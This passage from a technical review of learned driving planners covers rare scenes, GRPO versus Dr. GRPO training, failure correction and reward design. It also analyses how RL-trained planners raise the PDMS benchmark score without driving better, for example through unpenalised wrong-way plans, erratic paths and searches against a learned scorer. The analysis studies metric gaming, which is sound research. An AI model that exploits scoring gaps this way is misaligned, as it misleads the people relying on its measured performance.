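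These scores need some care because the test had no rated paths for this part of the data. It instead treated the human driver's recorded path as ideal and gave it a score of 10. A plan also scores 10 if it stays within a set tolerance of that path. At higher speeds, the tolerance after three seconds is 1 metre to the side and 4 metres along the road. The score then falls tenfold for each further tolerance width. When the plans were compared by plain distance instead, the fine-tuned standard encoder beat InternVL3-1B.

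Feature width also matters. When Dong and colleagues shrank the 38B model's features from 5,120 numbers to 256, its score fell from 8.17 to 7.68, below the fine-tuned standard encoder's score. Every scene in the dataset is unusual, so the comparison can't show whether pretraining helps more in rare scenes than in ordinary ones.

Planners still seem to struggle with the hardest scenes. On the public leaderboard as of December 2025, five of the six planners that Dong and colleagues list had their lowest score in "Spotlight", a category of hand-picked difficult cases. Dong and colleagues' own planner scored 7.09 there, against 7.86 overall.

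Pretraining alone is also not enough for a model to recognise work-zone equipment. Xie and colleagues cite tests on real US work zones in which the best of three web-pretrained models, with no training on work zones, scored 4.2 out of 100 for outlining and naming objects, while a model trained on work-zone images scored 38.0. Newer pretrained models might do better, and a planner can avoid a barrier without knowing its name. Still, pretraining seems more useful as a starting point for learning from driving data than as a replacement for examples of rare situations.

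### Drivers who behave differently

Other drivers can behave in unfamiliar ways even on a road that looks familiar. In many simulators, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that keeps each car in its lane at a safe distance from the one ahead. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested planners among eight kinds of traffic in 1,000 difficult scenes based on Waymo recordings. The planners received maps and the positions of other cars instead of images, so errors in interpreting images can't explain the results.

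A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and lane position. The averages below are out of 100.

| Planner | Among copies of the PPO planner | Among IDM cars | Among recorded cars | Among aggressive cars | Among cautious cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| SMART | 33.8 | 28.1 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 10.0 |
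| PDM-Closed | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 8.4 |

The PPO planner learned to drive through Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method. It trained in self-play, with copies of itself driving every car, and it performs best among those copies. This alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because the rule-based PDM-Closed also scores higher in that traffic than among IDM cars, which suggests that the traffic is easier.

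The collision rates are more convincing. The PPO planner caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself but at least ten times as many among IDM cars, and training for up to 100 billion simulated steps didn't close the gap. Apparently the planner learned to anticipate only the kind of driver it trained with, so more of the same training couldn't prepare it for others.

SMART, which learned by imitating Waymo recordings, did best among recorded cars and badly among cautious ones. Cautious traffic was also the worst for PDM-Closed, because cars that wait for everyone else can block the way, and PDM-Closed can't change lanes to get round them.

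Camera-based planners that copy human drivers may have a similar weakness in a city where people drive differently, but this experiment didn't test them. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest more varied training traffic as one remedy. GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, gave its simulated drivers different priorities so that they drove in different styles. Training it took 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

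## Why reinforcement learning struggles on the hardest scenes

Adding rare situations to the training data helps only if the planner can learn from its mistakes in them. Reinforcement learning should make this possible, because it scores the planner's own plans, including those that leave the road or hit someone. But GRPO, the RL method that most vision-language planners use, sometimes gives a crash no more weight than slightly slow progress, and it gets no training signal from a scene where every sampled plan scores zero.

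### From eight scores to one update

For each training scene, GRPO works in five steps:

1. The planner samples a group of plans, often eight.
2. A program scores each plan, for example with PDMS on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each plan's score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean.
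5. It makes plans with a positive result more likely and plans with a negative result less likely.

The number that comes out of step 4 is the plan's advantage. For plan i with reward r_i, it is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Most versions also limit how much one update can change a plan's probability, and some add a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained planner.

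Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", for training language models on mathematics problems. It leaves out the division:

A_i = r_i − group mean

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length, but this hardly matters for a planner whose plans all have the same number of tokens.

The table shows the advantages for four possible groups of eight plans.

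| Scores of the eight plans | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.95, four at 0.93 | +1 and −1 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
| Four at 0.90, four at 0 | +1 and −1 | +0.45 and −0.45 |
| One at 0.90, seven at 0 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.79 and −0.11 |
| All eight at 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first group, every plan is good, and half make slightly more progress than the rest. In the second, half the plans crash or leave the road. GRPO gives the two groups identical advantages, while Dr. GRPO gives the second group advantages 45 times as large.

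Liu and colleagues called this problem "question-level difficulty bias", because the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the effect for pass/fail rewards and large groups. If a share p of the plans for a scene succeed, GRPO weights an improvement in that scene by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 when half the plans succeed, 3.3 when 10% or 90% do, and about 10 when 1% or 99% do. In Dr. GRPO, the weight is always 1.

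So the division favours a scene where one plan in eight succeeds over one where four in eight do, which means difficulty alone doesn't put a scene at a disadvantage. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that in a language model, among groups with mixed results, the division scaled up the updates for the hardest problems by 17% more than those for easy ones.

When all eight scores are the same, the advantages are all zero with or without the division. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that the penalty for moving away from the starting model dominates training on such problems, which holds the model in place without improving it. Pass/fail rewards can make groups with identical scores very common. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model learned to answer questions about driving scenes, and by the end of its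 500 training steps, every group in the logs had identical rewards.

Under PDMS, plans that fail a gate all score exactly zero, so a scene where every plan fails produces no advantages. An easy scene still produces full-size advantages from trivial differences, because progress varies continuously and good plans rarely get exactly the same score.

### NoRD with and without the division

The clearest driving example is NoRD, the planner that scored so low after imitation learning alone. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026, *NORD*) deliberately kept its imitation stage small. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on 80,000 NAVSIM samples without written reasoning, and relied on RL for most of the learning.

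| Measure on navtest | Imitation only | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 76.66 | 77.18 | 85.62 |
| Avoiding collisions | 96.45 | 91.89 | 97.56 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 86.37 | 90.12 | 94.92 |
| Progress | 71.58 | 80.06 | 79.30 |
| Time to collision | 90.37 | 80.13 | 93.53 |

GRPO added only half a point, while Dr. GRPO added nine. To find out why, Rawal and colleagues sampled eight plans for each training scene from the imitation-trained planner. The gates split the scores into zeros and fairly high values. In scenes with a group mean above 0.8 or below 0.15, the eight plans had similar scores. In scenes with a mean between 0.2 and 0.65, which included manoeuvres such as sharp turns, some plans succeeded but more failed.

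During GRPO training, the number of scenes in this middle range hardly changed, while more and more scenes moved close to 1. With Dr. GRPO, the middle scenes improved as well. Rawal and colleagues concluded that the division had weakened the signal from the scenes where the planner had most to learn, and that this was the difficulty bias Liu and colleagues described.

The subscores suggest that GRPO did change how the planner drives. The planner made much more progress and left the road less often, but it also caused more collisions and kept much smaller time margins. The first group in the example may explain why. In an easy scene, the plans may differ only in progress, and the division turns even a tiny difference into a full-size update that favors driving further. Many such updates could make the planner too fast for the harder scenes.

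However, the formula doesn't fully account for the result. Rawal and colleagues say that most of the training scenes had widely varying scores. GRPO gives every group with mixed scores the same overall weight, so those scenes should still have had the most influence on training. Perhaps the easy scenes all trained the planner to drive faster, while each sharp turn needed a different correction. The experiment can't confirm this. Leaving out the division also makes the advantages smaller overall, so a lower learning rate might have helped GRPO too.

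The gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is also unusually large. On mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues mainly found that Dr. GRPO shortened wrong answers while accuracy stayed about the same. In the study that rewarded Highway Code rules, GRPO came within 0.3 percentage points of Dr. GRPO.

### ReCogDrive improves with standard GRPO

Standard GRPO works well on ReCogDrive. Fu and colleagues compared three pairs of ReCogDrive-2B models before and after standard GRPO, with groups of eight plans, and PDMS rose by 4.14 to 4.84 points. If the division stopped planners from learning in difficult scenes, these gains should have been small.

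They separated the gates' contribution to the gain from that of the other PDMS terms. Scenes in which the gates moved from zero to a positive value accounted for 52% to 57% of the improvement, or about 2.2 to 2.8 points. If each of those scenes gained around 90 points, there would be roughly 290 to 370 of them among the 12,146 test scenes.

Standard GRPO can therefore teach a planner to avoid complete failures. The division gives these failures less weight than they would have under Dr. GRPO, but their advantages are still as large as those from any other evenly split group. This is strong evidence against a general claim that GRPO can't learn from varied scores, though it doesn't rule out difficulty bias in NoRD.

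The two planners differ in several ways that could matter. ReCogDrive started about ten points higher, uses diffusion instead of action tokens, and trained for 14,530 updates, compared with 160 for NoRD. The number of updates is unlikely to be the main reason, since NoRD gained nine points in 160 updates with Dr. GRPO. ReCogDrive's training also includes a small imitation term (coefficient 0.1) that keeps its plans close to those it had already learned. That term could have prevented the shift toward faster, riskier driving seen in NoRD, but Fu and colleagues didn't test it separately.

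### Does a weak starting model cause the problem?

Rawal and colleagues blame the combination of GRPO and a weak starting model. This makes sense, because a planner that handles sharp turns less than half the time produces many groups that mix successes and failures, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards gives evenly mixed groups the least weight. They contrast NoRD with AutoVLA, which improved by 9% with GRPO after imitation learning on more than 212,000 samples with written reasoning.

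But AutoVLA doesn't seem to have been especially strong before RL. Its published PDMS after RL is 89.1, so a 9% improvement implies a starting score of about 82, only five points above NoRD's. If the strength of the starting model decides whether GRPO works, then either this small difference matters a great deal, or the extra data and reasoning help in some way that PDMS doesn't measure.

Reinforcement learning can also fail when the planner starts out strong. In *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used imitation learning to bring a planner called Curious-VLA to a PDMS of 87.6. They then trained it with GRPO on scenes chosen for their difficulty, and the score fell to 35.2. Training on random scenes or the full training set led to a similar drop. After training on the difficult scenes, the planner scored 94.9 for progress but 43.7 for staying on the drivable area,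 which means it left the road in more than half of the test scenes.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a "narrow policy". Imitation learning teaches a planner to produce nearly the same plan every time. When they sampled eight plans per scene from an ordinary imitation-trained model, the end points were only 0.20 metres apart on average. Such similar plans get similar scores, which they argue shrinks the advantages to almost nothing and leaves GRPO without a signal.

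This explanation fits a planner that stops improving more than it fits one that collapses. Dividing by a small standard deviation keeps the advantages near plus and minus 1 until the scores are almost exactly equal. Meaningless differences between nearly identical plans can therefore produce large updates, which is the problem Rawal and colleagues describe. The high progress score also fits that account. Before RL, Chen and colleagues had also widened the spread of end points to 0.80 metres by training on extra feasible paths for the same scenes.

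Their remedy was to choose the training scenes by how much the scores vary. For each scene, they sampled many plans and estimated a success rate p from the average score. With eight plans, the chance that all succeed or all fail is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This chance is below 1% when p is 0.5 but about 66% when p is 0.95. They kept scenes where the chance was low and the spread of scores was close to what pass/fail results would give. The second check should also remove scenes with scores like 0.95 and 0.93. The standard deviation of those scores is 0.01, while pass/fail results with the same mean would give 0.24.

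Training with GRPO on the selected scenes raised the score from 87.6 to 89.6, and repeating the selection three times during training raised it to 90.1. A simpler filter for varied scores reached 88.8. All of these runs kept the division, so removing trivial comparisons from the data may have much the same effect as removing the division from the formula.

Rawal and colleagues preferred to change the formula because selecting scenes requires simulating many plans per scene, which they consider generally too computationally demanding for driving. Chen and colleagues did select scenes, using NAVSIM's four-second plans, but this would take more computation in a closed-loop simulator.

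The collapse isn't typical of GRPO, since ReCogDrive and AutoVLA both improved with it. Starting from a weak planner may make collapse more likely, but the choice of training scenes and the method used to keep the planner close to its earlier behaviour probably matter at least as much.

### When all eight plans fail

Neither scene selection nor Dr. GRPO solves a scene in which every sampled plan fails. Liu and colleagues point out that RL can't improve a model on a problem if the model never samples a success. One common response, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes and DAPO uses, is to detect groups with identical rewards and sample again. This avoids updates that would teach the planner nothing, but the scene stays unsolved if the planner still can't find a good plan.

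Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures*, help the planner correct its failed plans. Their planner, ELF-VLA, has 8 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before giving a path. When a plan scores below 0.8 on PDMS, a larger vision-language model, acting as a teacher, receives the plan, its score and the human driver's path. It then writes a report on what went wrong and how to correct it. In one left turn, for example, the planner had placed an important obstacle about 16 metres ahead when it was about 11 metres away.

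The planner then makes a new plan with the report in its prompt. If this plan beats all eight originals, it joins the group as a ninth. Suppose the originals all score 0, which gives no training signal, and the new plan scores 0.9. Counting PDMS alone, the group mean is now 0.1. The new plan gives a strong signal because its advantage is +2.83 when divided by the group's standard deviation, or +0.8 without the division.

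The planner won't have the report when it drives, so it has to learn to produce the corrected plan without it. At first the planner may give that plan a very low probability, which makes the updates unstable. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the formula for the corrected plan to give its unlikely tokens more weight. Without this change, the final PDMS was 89.3 instead of 91.0.

| Training | PDMS | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the drivable area |
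|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.4 | 98.5 | 95.5 |
| GRPO | 89.0 | 98.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, adding the human's path to the group | 89.2 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, retrying after simple rule-based feedback | 89.6 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| ELF-VLA | 91.0 | 98.9 | 98.1 |

During training, all the sampled plans scored below 0.8 in 2.73% of scenes with GRPO and 1.08% with ELF-VLA. Adding the human's path directly helped much less, even though it was usually a good plan. Luo and colleagues think that path was too unlike anything the planner would produce itself. The teacher also receives the human's path, so part of ELF-VLA's advantage may come from turning that path into a plan that is easier for the planner to learn.

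Correcting complete failures accounts for only a small part of the gain, and the rest seems to come from correcting mediocre plans. When the teacher corrected only plans that scored zero, the PDMS was 89.4, only 0.4 points above ordinary GRPO. Raising the threshold to 0.5 gave 90.1, and 0.8 gave the best result.

Scene selection also mattered. Luo and colleagues trained on 24,000 of 85,000 scenes, leaving out those where the planner consistently did well. The final score was 91.0 with the selected scenes, compared with 88.9 with 24,000 random ones and 89.1 with all 85,000. One corrected plan per group was enough, and adding as many as four lowered the score to 89.0.

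*FIRE-VLA* (2026) compared its failure-based training with GRPO by measuring how far the plans were from the human's path. FIRE-VLA's average error was 0.35 metres lower, although GRPO had smaller errors at the median and the 95th percentile. When the comparison counted every error above 20 metres as exactly 20, GRPO had the lower average. FIRE-VLA's advantage therefore came from preventing a few errors of more than 20 metres, which are rarely harmless, and it was slightly worse on typical plans.

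### Adding rewards together

Yang and colleagues point out that good driving involves trade-offs between safety, progress and comfort, while RL needs a single number for each plan. The gates in PDMS put safety first, but many training rewards add further terms to the score, and these can outweigh safety.

ELF-VLA's reward is the sum of three parts, each between 0 and 1: PDMS, correct output format, and how close the plan ends to where the human driver ended. The last part is 1 within 2 metres and falls in steps to 0 beyond 15 metres. A plan that hits a pedestrian but ends within 2 metres of the human driver's endpoint gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A plan that stops safely but ends 16 metres short might get 0.58 + 1 + 0 = 1.58, so the plan that crashes gets the higher reward.

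That case may be rare, since human drivers in the training data seldom hit anyone. But the extra terms also affect scenes in which every plan has a PDMS of zero. The plans may still end at different distances from the human's end point, so GRPO gets a signal, which favours the crash that ends nearest to that point. This may move the planner towards a safe path in some scenes, but the reward doesn't guarantee it.

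Adding rewards before calculating advantages also hides which requirement a plan failed. Suppose seven of eight plans are safe and four are comfortable, and a plan gets one point for safety and one for comfort. A comfortable but unsafe plan and a safe but uncomfortable one both get 1 point, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. *GDPO* (2026) proposes calculating a separate advantage for each reward and then adding them. Before a final rescaling, the unsafe plan gets +1 for comfort and −2.65 for safety, a total of −1.65, while the uncomfortable plan's total is −0.62.

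This works less well in a hard scene. If only one of the eight plans is safe, being unsafe lowers a plan's advantage by just 0.38, because most of the group is unsafe too. A comfortable but unsafe plan then has an advantage of +0.62, so training makes it more likely. A gate avoids this by giving every unsafe plan a score of zero.

Another suggestion, from *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, is to multiply the reward for correct answers by a larger weight in safety-critical scenes. Under standard GRPO, this can have no effect. All eight samples in a group come from the same scene and share the same weight, so if they differ only in whether they are correct, a larger weight increases the reward differences and their standard deviation by the same factor. GRPO divides the differences by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so doubling the weight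 would double the advantages.

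## Raising the score without driving better

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring plans more likely, so it improves driving only to the extent that the score measures good driving. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. PDMS is now a target both in training, where developers use it as a reward, and during driving, when some planners search for the plan with the highest predicted PDMS.

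In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu and colleagues looked for ways in which driving can get worse while the score stays the same or rises. They split the scoring into four steps:

1. Execution: the tracking controller and the bicycle model turn the plan into the motion of a simulated car.
2. Measurement: a program measures that motion, for example how hard the car brakes.
3. Subscores: each measurement becomes a number from 0 to 1, often through a pass/fail limit.
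4. Aggregation: the PDMS formula combines the subscores.

As a formula, this is

score = G(h(m(T(plan))))

where T is execution, m is measurement, h is the conversion to subscores and G is aggregation. A difference between two plans affects the score only if it survives all four steps. The controller can smooth it away, both plans can fall on the same side of a limit, or the formula can give the subscore no weight.

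### Wrong-way plans with the same score

NAVSIM's first version calculates a subscore for driving direction, but PDMS gives it a weight of zero. To show the effect, Zhu and colleagues took plans that follow the centre of the route and shifted them 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side without changing their speed. They used the map to confirm that the shifted plans ran against traffic, allowing for Singapore driving on the left. They kept only pairs of original and shifted plans in which both avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly the same progress, and had identical scores for time to collision and comfort.

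This left 42 pairs from 37 navhard scenes. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.80 metres against traffic, but the mean PDMS of the two groups differed by only about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If driving direction had been a gate in PDMS, as it is in EPDMS, the wrong-way plans would have scored about 0.80 lower.

The test leaves out scenes where an oncoming car was close enough to affect the score. In those scenes, PDMS would usually penalise a wrong-way plan for the collision or the small time margin. But when the oncoming lane is empty for four seconds, PDMS does not penalise a plan for driving in it, even just before a blind bend.

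### Comfort limits that plans almost never reach

PDMS checks comfort only against fixed limits. Zhu and colleagues scored 24 planner configurations on all of navtest, and the comfort check failed in 410 of 291,504 cases (0.14%). One of the six comfort checks can't fail, because the motion model always gives a sideways acceleration of zero.

On navhard, DiffusionDrive, its RL-trained successor DiffusionDriveV2 and the human driver averaged only 32% to 38% of the limit, even on the check where they came closest to it. Their motion could therefore become more than twice as harsh in a typical scene without lowering the score.

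This also matters when a planner chooses among its own candidates. DiffusionDriveV2 produces 800 per scene, and in 274 of the 450 navhard scenes, several of them tied for the highest PDMS. An average tie involved about 147 candidates. Their planned peak sideways acceleration ranged from about 1 to 6.3 m/s², but PDMS does not favor the gentler ones.

Rough motion doesn't explain most of DiffusionDriveV2's higher score, though. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass/fail comfort check with three graded versions, the planner kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over DiffusionDrive.

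The unscored changes can also be too small to matter much. On nuPlan, RL raised the Plan-R1 planner's closed-loop score from 85.5 to 88.9 with non-reactive traffic. Its comfort subscore hardly changed, although its average peak jerk along the road rose by 18% to 0.90 m/s³. That jerk is still far below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13 m/s³, so passengers would probably barely notice the increase.

### Smoothing by the tracking controller

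PDMS scores the motion of a simulated car, which doesn't follow the plan exactly and usually moves more smoothly than planned. After RL, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's average peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDriveV2's plans to test how much the score depends on a plan's shape. They replaced each position, except the first and last, with the average of itself and its two neighbours. For example, a point 0.6 metres to one side of its neighbours moves 0.4 metres back towards them.

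Smoothing cut heading jitter, a measure of how erratically a path changes direction, by 70% on navhard and by 74% on another set of difficult scenes. PDMS changed by less than 0.01 on both. Evening out the speed in Qwen-Drive's RL-trained plans nearly halved their sharpest speed change and lowered PDMS by only 0.0002. In one scene that Zhu and colleagues chose as an illustration, a visibly wavy plan scored 0.979, while the human driver's smooth path scored 0.878.

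Zhu and colleagues point out that a controller that smooths the plan isn't a flaw in the benchmark, and real cars need a controller too. But a planner trained with such a controller may work well only with a similar one. For three of the RL-trained planners they tested, the gain became a loss when the simulator followed the plans exactly and the planner kept replanning.

### What changes after reinforcement learning

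None of this proves that RL makes planners exploit the gaps in the score. To test this, Zhu and colleagues compared released planners on navtest before and after RL. All scores in the table are out of 100, and EPDMS is for single plans.

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 99.3 → 98.2 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
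| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 84.2 → 85.9 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 99.6 → 99.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive → V2 | 88.1 → 90.9 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 99.4 → 98.5 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 71.5 → 81.2 | 96.7 → 98.2 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The first four planners improved on PDMS but got worse at driving direction and lane keeping, and their plans became more erratic. The direction scores fell only slightly, but navtest is large. ReCogDrive-2B's loss of 1.1 points is equivalent to about 130 more plans failing the direction check completely, or twice as many getting half marks. (This version of the check ignores junctions, where the correct direction is often unclear.)

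RL often made these planners worse at things PDMS doesn't measure, but their higher PDMS still reflects some safer driving. Over half of ReCogDrive-2B's gain came from scenes where its plans no longer failed a gate.

### Higher or lower EPDMS after RL?

EPDMS includes driving direction and lane keeping, so it should be harder to raise without driving better. Zhu and colleagues found that it rose for both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive. But Fu and colleagues found that it fell, also on navtest:

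| Planner | EPDMS | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.39 → 81.28 | 86.18 → 27.50 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.74 → 80.65 | 85.40 → 21.45 |
| Qwen-Drive | 85.75 → 81.96 | 63.69 → 19.67 |
| NoRD | 76.26 → 84.47 | 81.88 → 80.03 |

For the first three planners, EPDMS fell by 3.79 to 6.08 points. The disagreement comes mainly from extended comfort, which Fu and colleagues included and Zhu and colleagues left out of their navtest scores.

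Extended comfort compares two consecutive plans over the period that both cover. Suppose one plan has the car braking two seconds from now, and the next has it accelerating at that moment. Each can be smooth on its own, but a car that switches from one to the other will lurch. The subscore is 1 only if the simulated motions from the two plans are close in acceleration, jerk, turning rate and how fast the turning rate changes. For example, the typical difference in acceleration must be no more than 0.7 m/s².

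The loss in extended comfort accounts for most of the disagreement. Extended comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16 in EPDMS, so ReCogDrive-2B's loss of 58.7 points lowers EPDMS by up to 7.3 points. Without that loss, EPDMS would rise by about 2 points instead of falling by 5.1, which is close to the rise of 1.9 that Zhu and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Qwen-Drive gives a rise of about 1.7, and they measured 1.9.

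The two studies' ReCogDrive-8B models still differ because Fu and colleagues did their own RL training. The lane-keeping scores for ReCogDrive-2B before RL are also very different (97 and 86), and neither paper explains why. Perhaps only one study applied the exception for rules that the human driver also broke.

Including extended comfort in the score changes which planner looks best. DriveBase+ has the highest PDMS in the study by Fu and colleagues, but its EPDMS is only 81.24. OneVL, which has no RL stage, scores about two points lower on PDMS but reaches 88.85 on EPDMS.

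Consecutive plans from DriveBase seem to disagree because of something the planner learned, not because of random sampling. When Fu and colleagues averaged four sampled plans, extended comfort rose by only half a point, and starting every plan from the same noise helped even less.

Zhu and colleagues did include extended comfort when they ran the official two-stage test on navhard. After RL, the combined EPDMS changed by less than one point for both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive, which could be due to chance. In the first stage, all three left the road less often, but their extended comfort scores fell by 44 to 56 points.

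### Why NoRD improved on most measures

NoRD shows that these losses can be avoided. After RL, it scored higher on PDMS, EPDMS, driving direction and lane keeping, and its plans became smoother. In the two-stage test, its EPDMS rose from 17.8 to 25.7.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that NoRD had more room to improve because it started with much lower scores. A planner that often leaves the road can improve its direction and lane keeping just by learning to stay on it.

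The way NoRD builds plans may also have helped. Rawal and colleagues cut the trajectories in its training data into half-second segments and grouped them into 2,048 typical movements. NoRD can build plans only from these movements, so each half-second is something a human driver might do. A diffusion planner can put each point almost anywhere, so RL can push it towards wavy paths when the score doesn't penalise them.

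AutoVLA's results fit this explanation. It also uses action tokens and was trained with RL, and it scores 83.2 on extended comfort. But WAM-Flow, another RL-trained planner with discrete outputs, scores only 32.5, so discrete outputs alone aren't enough for a high score. A proper test would train the same planner with and without the fixed movements.

NoRD's higher progress score is also easy to misread. PDMS gives zero progress to any plan that fails a gate, so

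average progress = share of plans that pass × average progress of those plans

The progress score was 0.817 × 0.846, or 0.69, before RL and 0.923 × 0.847, or 0.78, afterwards. It rose because more plans passed the gates. The planner had not learned to drive further in the scenes where it was already safe, and its plans were slightly slower and shorter on average.

### Searching for a high predicted score

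A planner can also optimise the score while it drives, with no further training. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a method called TOAD that does this with a scorer, a network trained to predict how well a plan will score. Most planners with a scorer use it only to choose among a set of finished plans. TOAD uses it to search for better ones:

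1. It converts the planner's chosen plan into a sequence of accelerations and turning rates.
2. It samples 64 variations of that sequence and calculates the path for each.
3. The scorer rates all 64 paths, and the search keeps the best eight.
4. It samples again around the average of those eight, usually for five rounds.
5. It uses the final average if the scorer rates it above the original plan, after a deduction for discomfort.

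The search also deducts points for moving away from the original plan, because the scorer is less reliable for plans unlike those it learned from. On navhard, TOAD raised DrivoR's EPDMS from 54.6 to 56.3 and that of a weaker planner, iPad, from 34.7 to 49.8. When the scorer is already part of the planner, as in DrivoR, the search takes about 2 milliseconds.

These gains depend heavily on the scorer. TOAD normally uses DrivoR's own scorer, which learned to rate freely generated plans. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with scorers from two other planners, DrivoR's EPDMS fell to 24.7 with GTRS-A's scorer and 40.1 with SparseDriveV2's. Those scorers had learned to rate only a fixed list of plans, so their ratings of other plans may be meaningless.

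The search caused only part of the drop. Using the GTRS-A scorer just to choose among DrivoR's existing plans lowered the EPDMS to 38.2, and searching then lowered it much further. With SparseDriveV2's scorer, choosing among existing plans gave 39.0, slightly worse than searching, so that scorer apparently ranked DrivoR's plans badly even before any search. Xu and colleagues added two safeguards. They stopped the search when the scorer's confidence dropped, and they accepted a new plan only if DrivoR's own scorer also rated it higher. These safeguards brought the EPDMS back to 54.2 and 54.8, about where it was without any search.

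Even with a good scorer, the search can make a plan worse. In a test with iPad, the true EPDMS peaked after five rounds and then fell. Removing the deduction for moving away from the original plan lowered the scores of DrivoR and iPad by more than 4 points each. With the normal settings, TOAD still made the plan worse in 21% to 35% of NAVSIM-v2 scenes, depending on the planner, and lowered the score by more than 0.1 in 5% to 17%. Most of the other losses were small reductions in progress.

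Even a scorer that predicted PDMS perfectly would miss what PDMS doesn't measure. Zhu and colleagues ran the search with a scorer that predicted PDMS and tracked the candidate it rated highest. After one round on navhard, that candidate's true PDMS had risen by 0.008, but its driving-direction score had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91 and its EPDMS from 0.809 to 0.795. TOAD's final plans lost less, probably because TOAD keeps them close to the original.

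When Zhu and colleagues used the version of TOAD that includes driving direction in its target, the direction score rose slightly instead of falling, from 0.993 to 0.994 in the first stage of navhard and from 0.937 to 0.939 in the second. This suggests that the earlier drop came from leaving direction out of the target, although the two versions also use different trained networks and weights.

TOAD's gains extend beyond the benchmark it optimises. In the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, it raised DrivoR's driving score on three of four datasets, most clearly on nuScenes, from 39.7 to 49.9. On the fourth, Waymo, the score fell from 44.2 to 42.8 as the car drove more cautiously and completed less of its routes.

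Safer plans also made less progress on navhard. With TOAD, iPad's second-stage collision score rose from 83.6 to 93.0, but its progress fell from 85.4 to 78.4. DrivoR's collision score had less room to improve, and its progress fell by less than 2 points.

### Rewarding legal driving and the right turn

The obvious response to a missing term is to add it to the reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, added two:

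- Command following is 1 if the plan ends close enough, measured sideways, to where the human driver ended, and 0 otherwise. This catches a plan that goes safely straight on when it should have turned.
- Legality is 0 if the plan runs a red light, 0.5 if it crosses a solid line, and 1 otherwise.

Legality is hard to calculate from a map, so Chen and colleagues used a large vision-language model, Qwen3.5, to score it from the front-camera image with the plan drawn on it. They then trained a much smaller model, with about a billion parameters, to predict the two new scores and the parts of PDMS.

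The small model agreed with the legality labels 97.6% of the time, but most of the plans are legal, so a model that called every plan legal would usually be right too. The labels also come from another model, so the figure doesn't show how often either model correctly identifies a red-light violation. For collisions and staying on the road, where the labels come from a simulator, the small model was right only about 81% of the time.

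Even so, RL with the small model's predicted PDMS as the whole reward raised the true PDMS of three planners by 1.2 to 1.6 points. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues calculated PDMS by the usual rules and used the model only for the two new terms:

reward = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C + 2 CF + 2 LG) / 16

CF is command following and LG is legality. Legality is not a gate here, so an otherwise perfect plan that runs a red light still gets 14/16, or 0.875. A plan that stops at the light gets less than that if its progress score is below 0.6. The reward would then favour running the light, but this can happen only when the rule-based planner used to measure progress doesn't stop there either.

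Chen and colleagues trained three planners with ordinary PDMS and with the wider reward, then compared them on navtest:

| Planner | PDMS | Avoiding collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 83.3 → 83.3 | 96.9 → 97.4 | 80.3 → 79.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.9 → 88.4 | 97.9 → 98.1 | 84.7 → 84.5 |
| AdaThinkDrive-8B | 89.3 → 89.9 | 98.2 → 98.6 | 85.1 → 84.5 |

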